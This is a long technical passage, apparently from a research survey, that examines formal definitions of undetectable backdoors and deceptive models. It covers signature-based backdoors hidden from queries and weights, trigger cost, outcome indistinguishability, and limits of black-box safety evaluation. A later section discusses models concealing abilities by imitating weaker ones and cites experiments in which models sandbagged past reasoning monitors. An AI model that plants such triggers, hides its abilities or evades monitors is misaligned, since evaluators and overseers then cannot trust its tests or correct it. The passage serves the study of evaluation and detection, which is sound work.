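One can also limit how much information the attacker's program contains. *Multi-Collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Paneth and Kalai, 2017) requires only that an attacker cannot find many more inputs with the same output than would fit in its stored information, called advice. By analogy, a test with room to store ten passwords could expose ten password-protected models but not a thousand. *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who stores any S bits about an idealised hash function and then makes T queries to it.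 According to *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input* (Dodis, Jain and colleagues, 2024), security proofs are often much harder when the attacker has advice.

Advice stops helping an attacker if enough randomness is added after the advice is prepared. Dodis, Guo and Katz proved this for salting, in which users mix a random string into the input of a hash function. With a salt no longer than the n-bit secret key, the attacker's chance of success is on the order of T/2^n, the same as with no advice. Limiting the length of the tests, or drawing the secret after fixing them, would therefore repair the phrase "passes every feasible test".

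Limiting the length of tests also deals with a problem that Bernstein and Lange (2013) found in standard security definitions. As *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* explains, these definitions include the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange give strong evidence that there are attacks on AES-128 that succeed with high probability in considerably fewer than 2^128 steps. Finding one would take more computation than trying all the keys, so these attacks don't threaten AES users, but the cipher still counts as broken under the standard definitions. Limiting tests to l bits bounds the computation needed to find one, because there are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most that length and one could in principle try them all.

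### Planted models that look honest

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two procedures. Train is the honest training algorithm. Backdoor produces a model and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to change an input slightly so that the backdoored model gives the opposite answer.

Under Definition 1, a backdoor is undetectable if no feasible evaluator can distinguish models made by Backdoor from models made by Train, whatever the data distribution.

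This is hidden presence, and it has a separate version for each kind of access the evaluator might have. Some properties of planted models follow from the definition alone. Measuring accuracy is a feasible test, so if honest models are accurate, planted ones must be accurate too, and triggers must be extremely rare in ordinary data. Similarly, if Train produced only classifiers without adversarial examples, any feasible evaluator would find a planted classifier just as robust, even though every input could have a trigger close to it.

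The definition excludes models that merely conceal how they work. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one such model, constructed by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. It fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else, yet no feasible evaluator can distinguish it from one that generalises well. The construction uses an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles a program so that readers cannot work out what it does. Ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs, so an evaluator who compared this model with honestly trained ones could reject it immediately.

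What counts as undetectable therefore depends on the benign distribution, which makes Definition 1 much better suited to tampering than to deception that arises by itself. If honest training sometimes produced deceptive models, they would be trivially undetectable under Definition 1, since models drawn from Train are indistinguishable from other models drawn from Train. For deceptive alignment, the useful comparison would be with the models that training would have produced if it had gone well, and nobody knows how to sample those.

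It also applies only to a source of models. A developer usually has one model and wants to know about that one.

### One model and a limited set of tests

Under Definition 2, a model is undetectably deceptive at level (l, t, k) if it has a trigger and passes every test that is at most l bits long, runs for at most t steps, and rejects a benign model with probability at most 2^(−k).

The limit on false alarms comes from the theory of statistical tests. Without it, a program that rejects everything would count as a test and no model would pass. The definition uses tests rather than short, fast descriptions because an evaluator runs tests, and the two are not interchangeable, given the gap Nandakumar and colleagues found between them.

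If a planting procedure satisfies Definition 1 with good enough numbers, nearly all the models it produces satisfy Definition 2. Let e be the largest advantage that any test within the limits has in telling planted models from benign ones. Each test rejects a benign model with probability at most 2^(−k), so it rejects a planted one with probability at most 2^(−k) + e. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) tests, and the probability that at least one of them rejects is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). So the fraction of planted models that fail any test is less than

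2^(l+1) × (2^(−k) + e).

With l = 40, k = 80 and e = 2^(−80), this is 2^41 × 2^(−79) = 2^(−38), or about one planted model in 275 billion. Benign models sometimes fail too, and setting e to zero gives a bound of 2^(−39) for them.

The bound holds because the tests are fixed before the secret is drawn at random, so it does not apply to a planter who picks a favourite password. Even a random draw can produce one of a few bad passwords, such as a string of 128 zeros, which a very short test would try.

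Definition 2 is weaker than Definition 1 in that it allows small statistical differences between planted and benign models. Suppose that one bit of the weights is 1 in 60% of planted models but only 50% of benign ones. An evaluator with a few hundred models from one source could use this bit to tell whether the source produces planted or benign models. With only one model, the bit is weak evidence, and a test based on it would have far too many false alarms to count under Definition 2.

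The derivation uses only the number of tests, so the tests themselves can be longer than 40 bits. Any realistic test would be, since 40 bits is only five characters of text. Each 40-bit string can instead be the number of a test in a library of 2^40 tests, about a trillion, written before the secret is drawn. The library could include every published detection method with a wide range of settings, and programs that analyze a model's weights and select what to try next. It could not include anything that depends on the secret, such as a tip from a person who knows the password. Without a library, covering all tests of up to 10,000 bits would require a secret longer than about 10,000 bits, because otherwise one of the tests could contain it.

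A planter with a 128-bit key also cannot expect e to be as small as 2^(−80) against every short, fast program that reads the weights. Suppose a planted model differs from a benign one only in 256 bits, which are the AES encryptions of the numbers 0 and 1 under a secret 128-bit key in the planted model and uniformly random in the benign one. Bernstein and Lange describe a trivial test that feeds these bits to MD5, an old hash function, and outputs the first bit of the result. About half of the 2^128 keys lead to a 1, but almost certainly not exactly half, and this imbalance gives the test a small advantage. They calculate that the advantage is at least 2^(−80) with probability above 99.997%, and at least about 2^(−65) with probability above 30%. The test uses no weakness of AES, so a better cipher with the same key length would not help.

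The MD5 test rejects about half of all benign models, so it does not count under Definition 2. A test that guesses the key does count, because a wrong key almost never produces the right 256 bits. With time for 2^60 guesses, it finds the key with probability 2^(−68). If no test within the limits does better, e is 2^(−68) and the bound on failing models rises to about 2^(−27), or one in 134 million. A 256-bit key would reduce the advantage of both tests to far below 2^(−80).

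### The cost of finding a trigger

Definitions 1 and 2 both depend on a benign distribution. An alternative that doesn't need one is to measure how hard it is to find a trigger for each model. A model then counts as undetectably deceptive if this difficulty exceeds the evaluator's budget.

Definition 3: the trigger cost of a model is the smallest value of

L + log(T/q)

over all programs of L bits that output a trigger within T steps with probability q.

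T/q is roughly the average number of steps needed to succeed by running the program repeatedly. The program may have access to the model as an oracle, which only answers queries, or as text, which includes the weights. Trigger cost is close to Levin's Kt, but also allows for programs that succeed only some of the time. A program that contains the password is no longer a problem, because a 128-bit password adds 128 bits to the program's length.

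Any successful evaluator gives an upper bound on the trigger cost. If a 1,000-bit program runs for 2^50 steps and finds a trigger in one run out of eight, the trigger cost is at most 1,000 + 50 + 3 = 1,053.

Conversely, a low trigger cost means that an evaluator can find a trigger without knowing how to look. The evaluator uses Levin's universal search, the parallel search behind Kt, but also restarts programs that make random choices and tries every output on the model. A program of L bits gets about 2^(−L) of the time. If it needs T/q steps on average to find a trigger, the whole search takes about 2^L × T/q steps, which is 2 to the power of the trigger cost, multiplied by the time needed to check an output. Universal search therefore takes about 2^L times as long as the best possible evaluator, even one that nobody has thought of.

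That factor makes the search useless in practice if the successful program is long. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the search takes 2^1000 times as long as running the program on its own. As with Definition 2, one can measure length relative to a library of known tools, so L counts only the bits needed to choose a tool and its settings.

Suppose, for example, that a model takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, to answer a prompt, and that the library makes the length of a guessing program negligible. A random password of 12 lowercase letters has 26^12, or about 2^56, possibilities. If the weights contain the output of a one-way function applied to the password, an evaluator who reads the weights can check a guess in perhaps 2^10 steps, without running the model.

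| Trigger | Guesses needed | Cost with queries only | Cost with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt in 2^20 | 2^20 | 60 | at most 60 |
| Random 12-letter password | 2^56 | 96 | 66 |
| 128-bit secret | 2^128 | 168 | 138 |

A chip that performs 2^50 steps a second would take about 17 minutes to run a test of 2^60 steps and about 18 hours to run one of 2^66. A test of 2^96 steps would take it some two million years, or about two years for a data centre with a million such chips. A test of 2^138 steps would take the same data centre more than nine trillion years. The 12-letter password is therefore hidden from nearly anyone who can only query the model, but someone with the weights and one such chip could find it within a weekend.

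These figures are upper bounds, since there might be a better method than guessing. For the 128-bit password and an evaluator who can only query the model, a counting argument also gives a lower bound. A program that makes T queries finds a random password with probability at most T/2^128, so its success probability can reach q for at most a fraction T/(q × 2^128) of passwords. A program of L bits gives a trigger cost of C or less only if T/q is at most 2^(C−L). There are 2^L programs of that length, so together they can achieve this cost for at most a fraction 2^(C−128) of passwords at each running time. Summing over all lengths and running times, with the times rounded to powers of two, shows that at most a fraction of about C² × 2^(C−128) of passwords have a trigger cost of C or less, even if each query counts as a single step. For C = 100, that is about one password in 27,000. No comparable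 lower bound is known for an evaluator with the weights, because proving one would amount to proving that some function is hard to invert.

A trigger can be rare in testing and still have a low trigger cost. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) defines a separation between testing and deployment, in which triggers have probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, although one of the car's users drives in snow on nearly every trip. An evaluator who thinks of snow will find such a failure immediately, so its trigger cost is small however small ε is. Unlike trigger cost, Srivastava's definition requires the trigger to turn up in deployment.

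Universal search also requires a way of recognising harm. For the loan classifier, the evaluator needs to know which applicants should have been refused. A coding assistant that puts a subtle security flaw into every tenth program it writes has a very low trigger cost, since almost any list of ten requests includes a trigger. But if no reviewer can recognise the flaw, no search can identify a trigger. Definition 3 wrongly classes this assistant as easy to catch, so trigger cost is a sensible measure only for harm that people or programs can recognise.

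Ordinary jailbreaks are also a problem for trigger cost, which depends on a model's easiest trigger. A model with both a 128-bit password and an easy jailbreak therefore has a low trigger cost. Goldwasser and colleagues faced a similar problem in defining backdoors whose triggers cannot be copied. They wanted to require that someone who has seen many triggers still cannot make a new one, but a model may have adversarial examples of its own, and then no backdoor would meet the requirement. So they compare an attacker who can request triggers from the key-holder with an attacker who has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the triggers give the first attacker at most a negligible advantage. One could repair trigger cost similarly by counting only behaviour that is hard to elicit from benign models, but the definition would then depend on the benign distribution again.

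### Computational depth

Computational depth, the difference between K^t and K, measures structure that a short program can exploit only if it runs for longer than t steps. Under Definition 4, a deceptive model would be undetectable if its weights had very high computational depth. This definition fails for backdoors that are quick to plant, although it seems right for hidden structure.

For example, depth does not reveal the signature backdoor, even to someone who can compute depth exactly. A short program can add the signature check to an existing network in some number of steps s, and another short program can remove it. Given the original weights, describing the planted weights takes only the signature scheme's public key and the first program, so K^(t+s) of the planted weights is at most slightly above K^t of the original ones. Because the second program recovers the original weights,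 K cannot have fallen by much. Depth therefore rises by no more than the combined length of the key and the two programs, perhaps tens of thousands of bits, in a network whose weights may take up trillions.

Depth may be more informative about a model whose training used far more computation than its testing. Suppose testing is limited to t steps and training took ten thousand times as many. Given the training data, K of the weights is small because a program can rerun the training, but a program limited to t steps may have to list most of the weights one by one. The weights could then be very deep and contain the results of long computations that no evaluator with t steps could repeat.

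But an honest model trained in the same way would be just as deep, so depth can't distinguish it from a deceptive one. A long computation can also produce a result that is easy to see. Finding a winning strategy for a board game might take years of search, but a model that plays it shows the strategy in every match. High depth is at most a sign that the developer did little testing compared with training, so it doesn't work as a definition of deception.

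### Wrong predictions that fit the evidence

The coding assistant with unrecognisable flaws does not fit Definition 3, but an established theory covers models that are wrong in ways nobody can feasibly notice. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is about programs that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. These predictions are difficult to check because we see only whether each patient survived, not how likely they were to survive.

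The idea is to compare real outcomes with simulated ones. A test A receives a patient's data i and an outcome, and it may also have some access to the predictor p. The outcome is either what actually happened, o*, or the result o of a coin flip weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

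Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no feasible computation on their data can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance is wrong about every one, yet it passes every feasible test. Dwork and colleagues recognise the troubling implication of their results that a developer can end up with an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

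They distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing the predictor. At the first level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the predictions for those patients. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the code. Srivastava matches the top three levels to evaluators who, respectively, draw samples, choose their queries, and look inside the model.

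As in Definition 2, Dwork and colleagues fix the class of tests first. They start with any predictor, look for a test in the class that does better than ε, use it to correct the predictor, and repeat until no such test remains. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. If each test is a circuit of size s and sees only predictions for sampled patients, the final predictor has size at most on the order of s/ε². If a test can also make q queries to the predictor, the bound grows to s × q^(O(1/ε²)), because each corrected version may have to compute the previous version's answers. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100.

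Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting groups of k mutually connected points in a network takes about as long as the best known algorithms suggest. This result is less secure than it was, because the main argument for assumptions like this one was the conjecture about logic problems that was refuted in October 2026. Dwork and colleagues also prove a weaker version from the milder assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time, even with random choices. Either result supports their recommendation that auditors should be able to query risk-prediction software, not just see its past predictions.

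In these constructions, the predictor is usually larger than the tests it has to pass. But *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) uses "supersimulators", which can pass tests more complex than themselves. An evaluator with more computing power than the model may therefore still miss its errors.

A predictor can be outcome indistinguishable at the highest level of access and still contain a backdoor that anyone can read in its code, so outcome indistinguishability does not define hidden backdoors. Suppose the medical board reads the code and finds a password that makes the program predict certain death for anyone. The board has the same code whether the outcomes are real or simulated, so finding the password does not help it tell them apart. And if the password never occurs in real patient data, the predictions it changes have no effect on the simulated outcomes.

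| Definition | What it covers | What it leaves out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted models look honest | Tampering with hidden presence | Single models; deception that is normal for honest training | A benign distribution; constructions need hard problems |
| 2. Passes all tests within limits | A single model | Longer tests; tests with frequent false alarms | A benign distribution; a secret drawn after the tests are fixed |
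| 3. High trigger cost | Hidden triggers in a single model | Harm nobody can recognise; planted triggers in a model with easy jailbreaks | A specification of harm; a fixed machine or library |
| 4. High computational depth | Models with far more training than testing | Backdoors that are quick to plant; any difference between honest and deceptive models | A fixed machine and time limit |
| Outcome indistinguishability | Wrong predictions that fit observed outcomes | Triggers that are rare in real data | Real outcomes to compare with; a class of tests fixed beforehand |

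## What can an evaluator who only queries the model miss?

An evaluator who only queries a model sees a finite list of inputs and outputs. Many models agree with any such list, and some of them misbehave on other inputs. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) formalizes this problem for cases where no finite set of inputs settles whether a system is aligned. In those cases, a verifier that makes finitely many queries and never certifies a misaligned system must also reject some aligned ones, however much computing power it has.

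Agarwal's running example is a family of classifiers that output 1 on numbers above some threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except between those two numbers, so an evaluator who queries only outside that range cannot tell them apart. But an evaluator who knows the cutoff can distinguish these two with a single query at 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of wrongly rejected systems rules out this strategy by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned only after the evaluator has chosen its queries. A real evaluator usually knows in advance what counts as bad and can look where bad behaviour is likely. It is harder to determine whether such an evaluator could still miss a model's triggers.

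### Hiding a trigger from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that needs no cryptography. The planter divides an input's numerical entries into n groups, where n might be 2,048, and picks a secret string of n random bits. The backdoored model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative entries. If all n results match the secret string, the sign of one reserved entry determines the output, overriding the model's normal computation. Anyone who knows the string can turn any input into a trigger by changing the sign of at most one entry per group, plus the reserved entry. For anyone else, the probability that a given input is a trigger is 2^(−n).

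Choosing the queries cleverly does not help. Until a query hits a trigger, every answer is exactly what the original model would have given, so the answers carry no information about the secret string. The evaluator might as well have written all its queries before the planter picked the string. N queries therefore hit a trigger with probability at most N × 2^(−n). With n = 2,048, even 2^1000 queries would almost certainly miss every trigger.

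This bound assumes only a limit on the number of queries, so it holds even if the evaluator has unlimited computing power. It does not depend on the existence of one-way functions or any other unproved assumption, so hiding a backdoor from queries alone is easy.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this backdoor. Anyone who looks at the network can see the backdoor, and anyone who looks at the network or collects enough triggers can learn to make new ones. Replacing the odd-or-even check with a signature check fixes the second weakness, and the theorem needs one-way functions for this step.

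### Why a differing input would be a forgery

Let h be the original model, and split its input into a main part w, a single bit y, and a part σ with room for an n-bit signature. The planter generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and builds the model

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a chosen output, the key-holder sets y accordingly, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The construction doesn't depend on the internals of h, so it works for any model class, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also notes.

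Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoored counterpart of this kind, and no feasible evaluator with query access can tell the two apart. The proof turns a successful evaluator into a signature forger. The forger gets only the verification key. It trains an honest model h, which is feasible because the training algorithm is efficient. It then runs the evaluator and uses h to answer its queries, first checking whether each query contains a valid signature.

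As long as no query contains a valid signature, the answers are the same as the backdoored model's. The evaluator can therefore behave differently in the two cases only after it submits a valid signature, which the forger then has too. If the evaluator had an advantage of 10%, the forger would succeed at least 10% of the time. A secure signature scheme gives any feasible forger only a negligible chance of success, so the evaluator's advantage must also be negligible.

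The input must be large enough to hold the signature. A widely used type of signature is 512 bits long, which fits easily into a photograph or a long prompt. It would not fit in the low-order bits of a loan amount, so the loan example would need a longer application, perhaps one with scanned documents attached.

Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption for this result. The odd-or-even backdoor shows that hiding from queries doesn't require this assumption. The assumption adds protection against someone who has the weights and tries to find a trigger, and against someone who has seen triggers and tries to make another.

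### Triggers that cannot be copied

Suppose the bank intercepts a hundred doctored loan applications. If the backdoor used a fixed password, the bank could copy it from any one of them and use it to get any other application approved. The signature backdoor prevents this because each signature covers the rest of its application, so changing even the applicant's name makes the signature invalid. For the same reason, a customer of the profile-cleaning service can't resell the signature for use in other applications.

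This is what Goldwasser and colleagues mean by a non-replicable backdoor. Signature schemes provide non-replicability because, under the standard definition of security, a forger who has seen signatures on messages of its choice still cannot feasibly produce a new valid pair of message and signature.

The proof shows how an attacker without triggers can do as well as one who is given them. The attacker without triggers generates a new pair of keys, puts its own verification key into the model, and runs the other attacker's program on the result. Whenever that program requests a trigger, the attacker signs one with its own key. The program outputs two similar inputs on which the model disagrees. Neither can contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so the pair must exploit some weakness of the original model h. The pair therefore also works against the real backdoored model,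 so having its triggers gave the other attacker no advantage. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the argument for inputs in which the signed message is one particular feature.

The printed definition has a small gap. It bars the attacker from submitting an already obtained trigger as the second input of the pair, but not as the first. An attacker could therefore obtain one trigger and submit it and the original input in reverse order. Excluding obtained triggers from both positions closes the gap, and the proof still works.

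The planter can still be caught using a non-replicable backdoor. If the bank runs an intercepted application through the classifier, then runs it again without the signature, the decision changes for no legitimate reason. With one real trigger, the bank can therefore detect a backdoor that it could not have found with any feasible number of queries. But it still could not produce a second trigger to find out, for example, whether the backdoor can also cause refusals.

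### A lower bound on trigger cost

The forgery argument also bounds trigger cost, which is the length of a trigger-finding program plus the logarithm of its expected running time, for the cheapest such program. For every constant c, the trigger cost of the signature backdoor exceeds c log n for all but a negligible fraction of keys. (A trigger here is an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, so jailbreaks in the original model don't count.)

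To see why, suppose that for some constant c, the Levin complexity of a trigger given the weights were at most c log n for a non-negligible fraction of keys. Levin's universal search would then find a trigger for those keys in about 2^(c log n) = n^c steps, multiplied by the time needed to check a candidate, which is short because the verification key is public. Universal search would therefore forge signatures for those keys in polynomial time, contradicting the scheme's security. The argument covers trigger-finding programs that read the weights, since a forger can build the whole backdoored model from the verification key.

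A bound of this form implies little about any particular n. For example, log n is only 8 when n = 256. For real models, we need a concrete assumption about the signature scheme. Suppose that checking a candidate takes 2^20 steps, and that no program running for 2^120 steps can forge signatures with a success rate above one in a thousand, averaged over keys. If a key has a trigger cost of 99 or less, universal search takes at most about 2^119 steps on average, so it succeeds within 2^120 steps at least half the time. Therefore, at most one key in 500 has a trigger cost of 99 or less.

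The trigger cost also has a simple upper bound, because a program can contain the signing key and sign a message with it. If the key is 256 bits long, signing takes 2^20 steps and the signing code comes from a standard library, the trigger cost is at most about 276.

### Rare in testing, common in deployment

None of these backdoors does any harm until somebody with the key uses it. Srivastava studies models whose triggers turn up in deployment at a substantial rate, and asks how well an evaluator can estimate the average loss there. Losses run from 0 to 1. The evaluator tests m inputs, drawn at random from a testing distribution in which triggers have probability at most ε. In deployment their probability is at least δ, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse of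 two cases (a safe model and an unsafe one) is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The two models behave identically except on triggers, and their deployment losses differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the sample contains no trigger and the evaluator sees the same results for both models. It must then give the same estimate for both, so its average error over the two is at least δL/2. This argument gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof is looser because it first converts the estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

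Suppose a self-driving car always fails in snow and never otherwise. If one test in a thousand has snow and the owner drives only in snow, then ε = 0.001, and δ and L are both 1.

| Random tests | Chance of at least one trigger | Srivastava's bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.092 |
| 2,996 | 95% | 0.012 |
| 4,606 | 99% | 0.0025 |

About 3,000 tests are therefore enough to find the failure with 95% probability, and about 4,600 with 99%. These numbers are modest, but an evaluator does not know ε beforehand. If 2,996 tests all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that failures make up less than one in a thousand inputs *from the testing distribution*, but this puts no limit on δ. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that when systems adapt to the evaluation context, even exhaustive testing under one set of conditions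 may fail to separate hypotheses that differ only under other conditions.

An evaluator who chooses its own inputs can simply ask for snow. To defeat such an evaluator, Srivastava makes the trigger set random. A random polynomial assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every input, and the inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Each new query then hits a trigger with probability ε, whatever the earlier answers were, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. Srivastava uses a polynomial with m random coefficients, which is more randomness than this step needs, since the queries form a fixed list until one of them hits. The resulting lower bound on the evaluator's error is

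(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is far less alarming than the bound for random sampling because it contains ε in place of δ. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, the error is at least 0.000225. The extra risk is typically only about 0.001, so an evaluator who ran no tests and always reported zero extra risk would be wrong by only that much.

The bound also requires deployment to be spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can try, a condition Srivastava does not state. In the proof, Srivastava treats the extra risk as always equal to its average over random trigger sets, which is roughly correct only under that condition. If deployment consisted of a single input, for example, an evaluator could query that input and make no error.

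Srivastava explains why a random trigger set that is rare in testing is unlikely to be common in deployment. If the deployment distribution is fixed before the trigger set is drawn, each input is a trigger with probability ε, so on average triggers make up a share ε of deployment too. A particular draw can give a larger share, but the probability that the share reaches δ is at most ε/δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5, that is at most one draw in 500. Making triggers common requires privileged information, because someone has to choose the deployment inputs using knowledge of the trigger set. The snow example needs no such information only because the testers did not think of snow.

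### One-wayness is not enough

Srivastava's computational theorem concerns privileged information. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to invert only with a secret called the trapdoor. Each key s gives a function f_s. Inputs to the model are pairs (x, π), and a pair is a trigger if f_s(π) = x. Testing draws x and π at random, so a trigger appears with probability 2^(−n). In deployment, someone with the trapdoor picks x and computes the matching π, so every input is a trigger. Srivastava concludes that a feasible evaluator who can query the model but doesn't know s and can't compute f_s has only a negligible advantage in telling this model from a safe one.

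The proof covers three ways to find a trigger. The evaluator might invert f_s, which is infeasible because f_s is one-way. It might choose π and compute x = f_s(π), which it cannot do without s. Or it might guess at random, which almost never works. The proof does not cover a fourth possibility, that some fixed pair is a trigger under every key.

RSA, the best-known candidate for a trapdoor one-way function, has such a pair. Its public key consists of N, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e. RSA maps π to the remainder when π^e is divided by N. Since 1 to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger for every N and e. An evaluator who knows nothing about the key can therefore set off the bad behaviour on the first query by submitting (1, 1).

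This does not contradict the one-wayness of RSA, which concerns random outputs and is unaffected by one easy output among 2^n. RSA has several messages that equal their own encryption, though an evaluator needs only the most obvious one. MIT's *Solutions to Problem Set 3* (1997) reduces the search for these messages to the same equation modulo each of the two primes. Because e is odd, 0, 1 and −1 are always solutions for each prime, and combining them gives at least nine such messages. *Universal fixed messages and the Rivest-Shamir-Adleman cryptosystem* (Smith and Palmer, 1979) describes how fixed messages can sometimes be used in an attempt to factor N.

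Switching to a different function would not fix the proof, because one can alter any trapdoor permutation at two points so that it maps 0 to 0 under every key and is still hard to invert on random outputs. The theorem requires only that some class of models with these properties exists. This is true if one-way functions exist, but proving it takes a different trigger.

Signatures provide one, with a valid pair of message and signature as the trigger. The definition of security covers every pair that a forger might submit, including fixed ones. Srivastava's trigger check with RSA is the same as checking a "textbook" RSA signature, where π is a valid signature for a message x if π^e leaves remainder x when divided by the RSA modulus. Textbook signatures are easy to forge. Anyone with the public key can choose π first and compute the message it signs, and the pair (1, 1) is valid under any key.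 Practical schemes prevent this by hashing the message first. If the scheme is secure, an evaluator who knows the public key still cannot forge a signature, so Srivastava's condition that the evaluator cannot compute f_s is unnecessary.

Another repair uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. No feasible evaluator who queries F_k can tell its outputs from independent random strings. A pair (x, π) is a trigger if π = F_k(x), so to hit one, an evaluator would have to predict the n-bit value of F_k at some x. If F_k were a truly random function, each attempt would succeed with probability 2^(−n). A feasible evaluator who did noticeably better could tell F_k from a random function, which contradicts pseudorandomness. Someone who holds k can still fill deployment with triggers by attaching F_k(x) to each x.

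Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to plant backdoors in their general construction, though Srivastava mistakenly says they use pseudorandom functions. The difference matters once an evaluator sees the weights. An ordinary implementation has to contain the key k to check π = F_k(x), and anyone who reads k can produce triggers. A signature check requires only the verification key, which can't be used to sign.

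### What an evaluator can perceive

In all these constructions, the evaluator would recognise the bad behaviour if it saw it, but has trouble finding the input that triggers it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the evaluator may try every input but cannot see every difference. The coding assistant in the previous section is an example, because no reviewer can recognise its security flaws.

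Mahran represents each agent, whether evaluator or model, by a partition of all possible inputs into groups. Inputs that the agent cannot tell apart are in the same group, and the agent must respond to them in the same way. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. An evaluator can grade a test only if, within each of its own groups, every input has the same acceptable answers.

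Mahran's central device is the echo test, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. A model can pass on every input exactly when it is at least as sharp as the evaluator, provided each of the evaluator's groups contains some possible reply. A sharper model can ignore the extra detail and reply with a standard member of the right group. A model that can't distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can gives the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one. If its replies are random, it can pass both with probability at most 1/4, or at most 4^(−m) if the evaluator tries each input m times.

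In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a maths problem, with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty inputs. The judge reads only the final answer, so for the judge they fall into ten groups, each containing the two inputs with the same answer.

| Model | What it sees | Result on the echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals its ability | Reasoning and answer, but always replies with valid reasoning | Passes all twenty |
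| Matches the judge | Answer only | Passes all twenty, with the same replies |
| Honestly weaker | Answer only, and reads every 8 as a 3 | Fails |

A detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment would flag the honest weak model and clear the concealing model. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning helps only partly. The concealing model now fails on every flawed solution, but so does the model that really cannot see the reasoning, and their replies are still identical.

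Mahran concludes from this that if a strong model exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can tell them apart, however skilled the evaluator is. Passing a test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but an evaluator can infer from a failure that the model lacks the ability only by assuming that it is cooperating. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities, and that argument depends on the same assumption.

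By itself, the claim about exact imitation is nearly a tautology, since two systems that give the same output on every input cannot differ in their outputs. Its importance depends on whether real models can imitate exactly. Mahran's theory does not account for how hard imitation is. It shows that some rule for choosing replies would match the weaker model, but not whether the stronger model could find or compute that rule.

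Imitating a weak model might take a strong model little computation or a prohibitive amount. A strong model that contained a copy of the weak one could run the copy, which would take no more computation than using the weak model directly. Without a copy, it would have to predict the weak model's mistakes. If those mistakes depended on a pseudorandom function with a secret key, no feasible imitator could predict them, even after seeing many examples. An evaluator who had the weak model could then expose the imitation by comparing the two models' mistakes.

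But the evaluator would have to know which weak model to compare with. Mahran notes that any behaviour is the behaviour of some agent that conceals nothing. A model that imitates its target badly looks like a different honest model, unless the evaluator knows independently how honest weak models behave. The evaluator's computing power is also limited, so a practical imitation only has to be good enough that no feasible evaluator notices the difference.

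The experiments Mahran reviews suggest that imitation was far from perfect in the models tested. In one, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, but other prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. In another, models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models had no information about it and 16–36% when they did. These results concern particular models and methods of concealment, so they don't show how well a more capable model could conceal its abilities.

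Mahran's theory and the cryptographic results also differ in how many queries they allow the evaluator. Mahran's guarantee of catching a weaker model holds only if the evaluator tries both inputs that the model confuses, and the theory includes no estimate of how many queries it takes to find them. An evaluator who could try every input would find any password or signature backdoor, provided they could recognise the bad output.

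### Same answers, different reactions to training

Even an evaluator with unlimited queries and perfect perception learns only the function a model currently computes. Developers often update models after testing them, and two models that compute the same function can change in very different ways after the same update.

An evaluator who only queries a model can miss how further training will change it. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b. Setting a = b = 1 gives the same outputs as a = 100 and b = 0.01, so no query made before an update can distinguish the two versions. A small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first pair of weights and just over 10,000 for the second, so the same training example moves the second network's output about 5,000 times as far.

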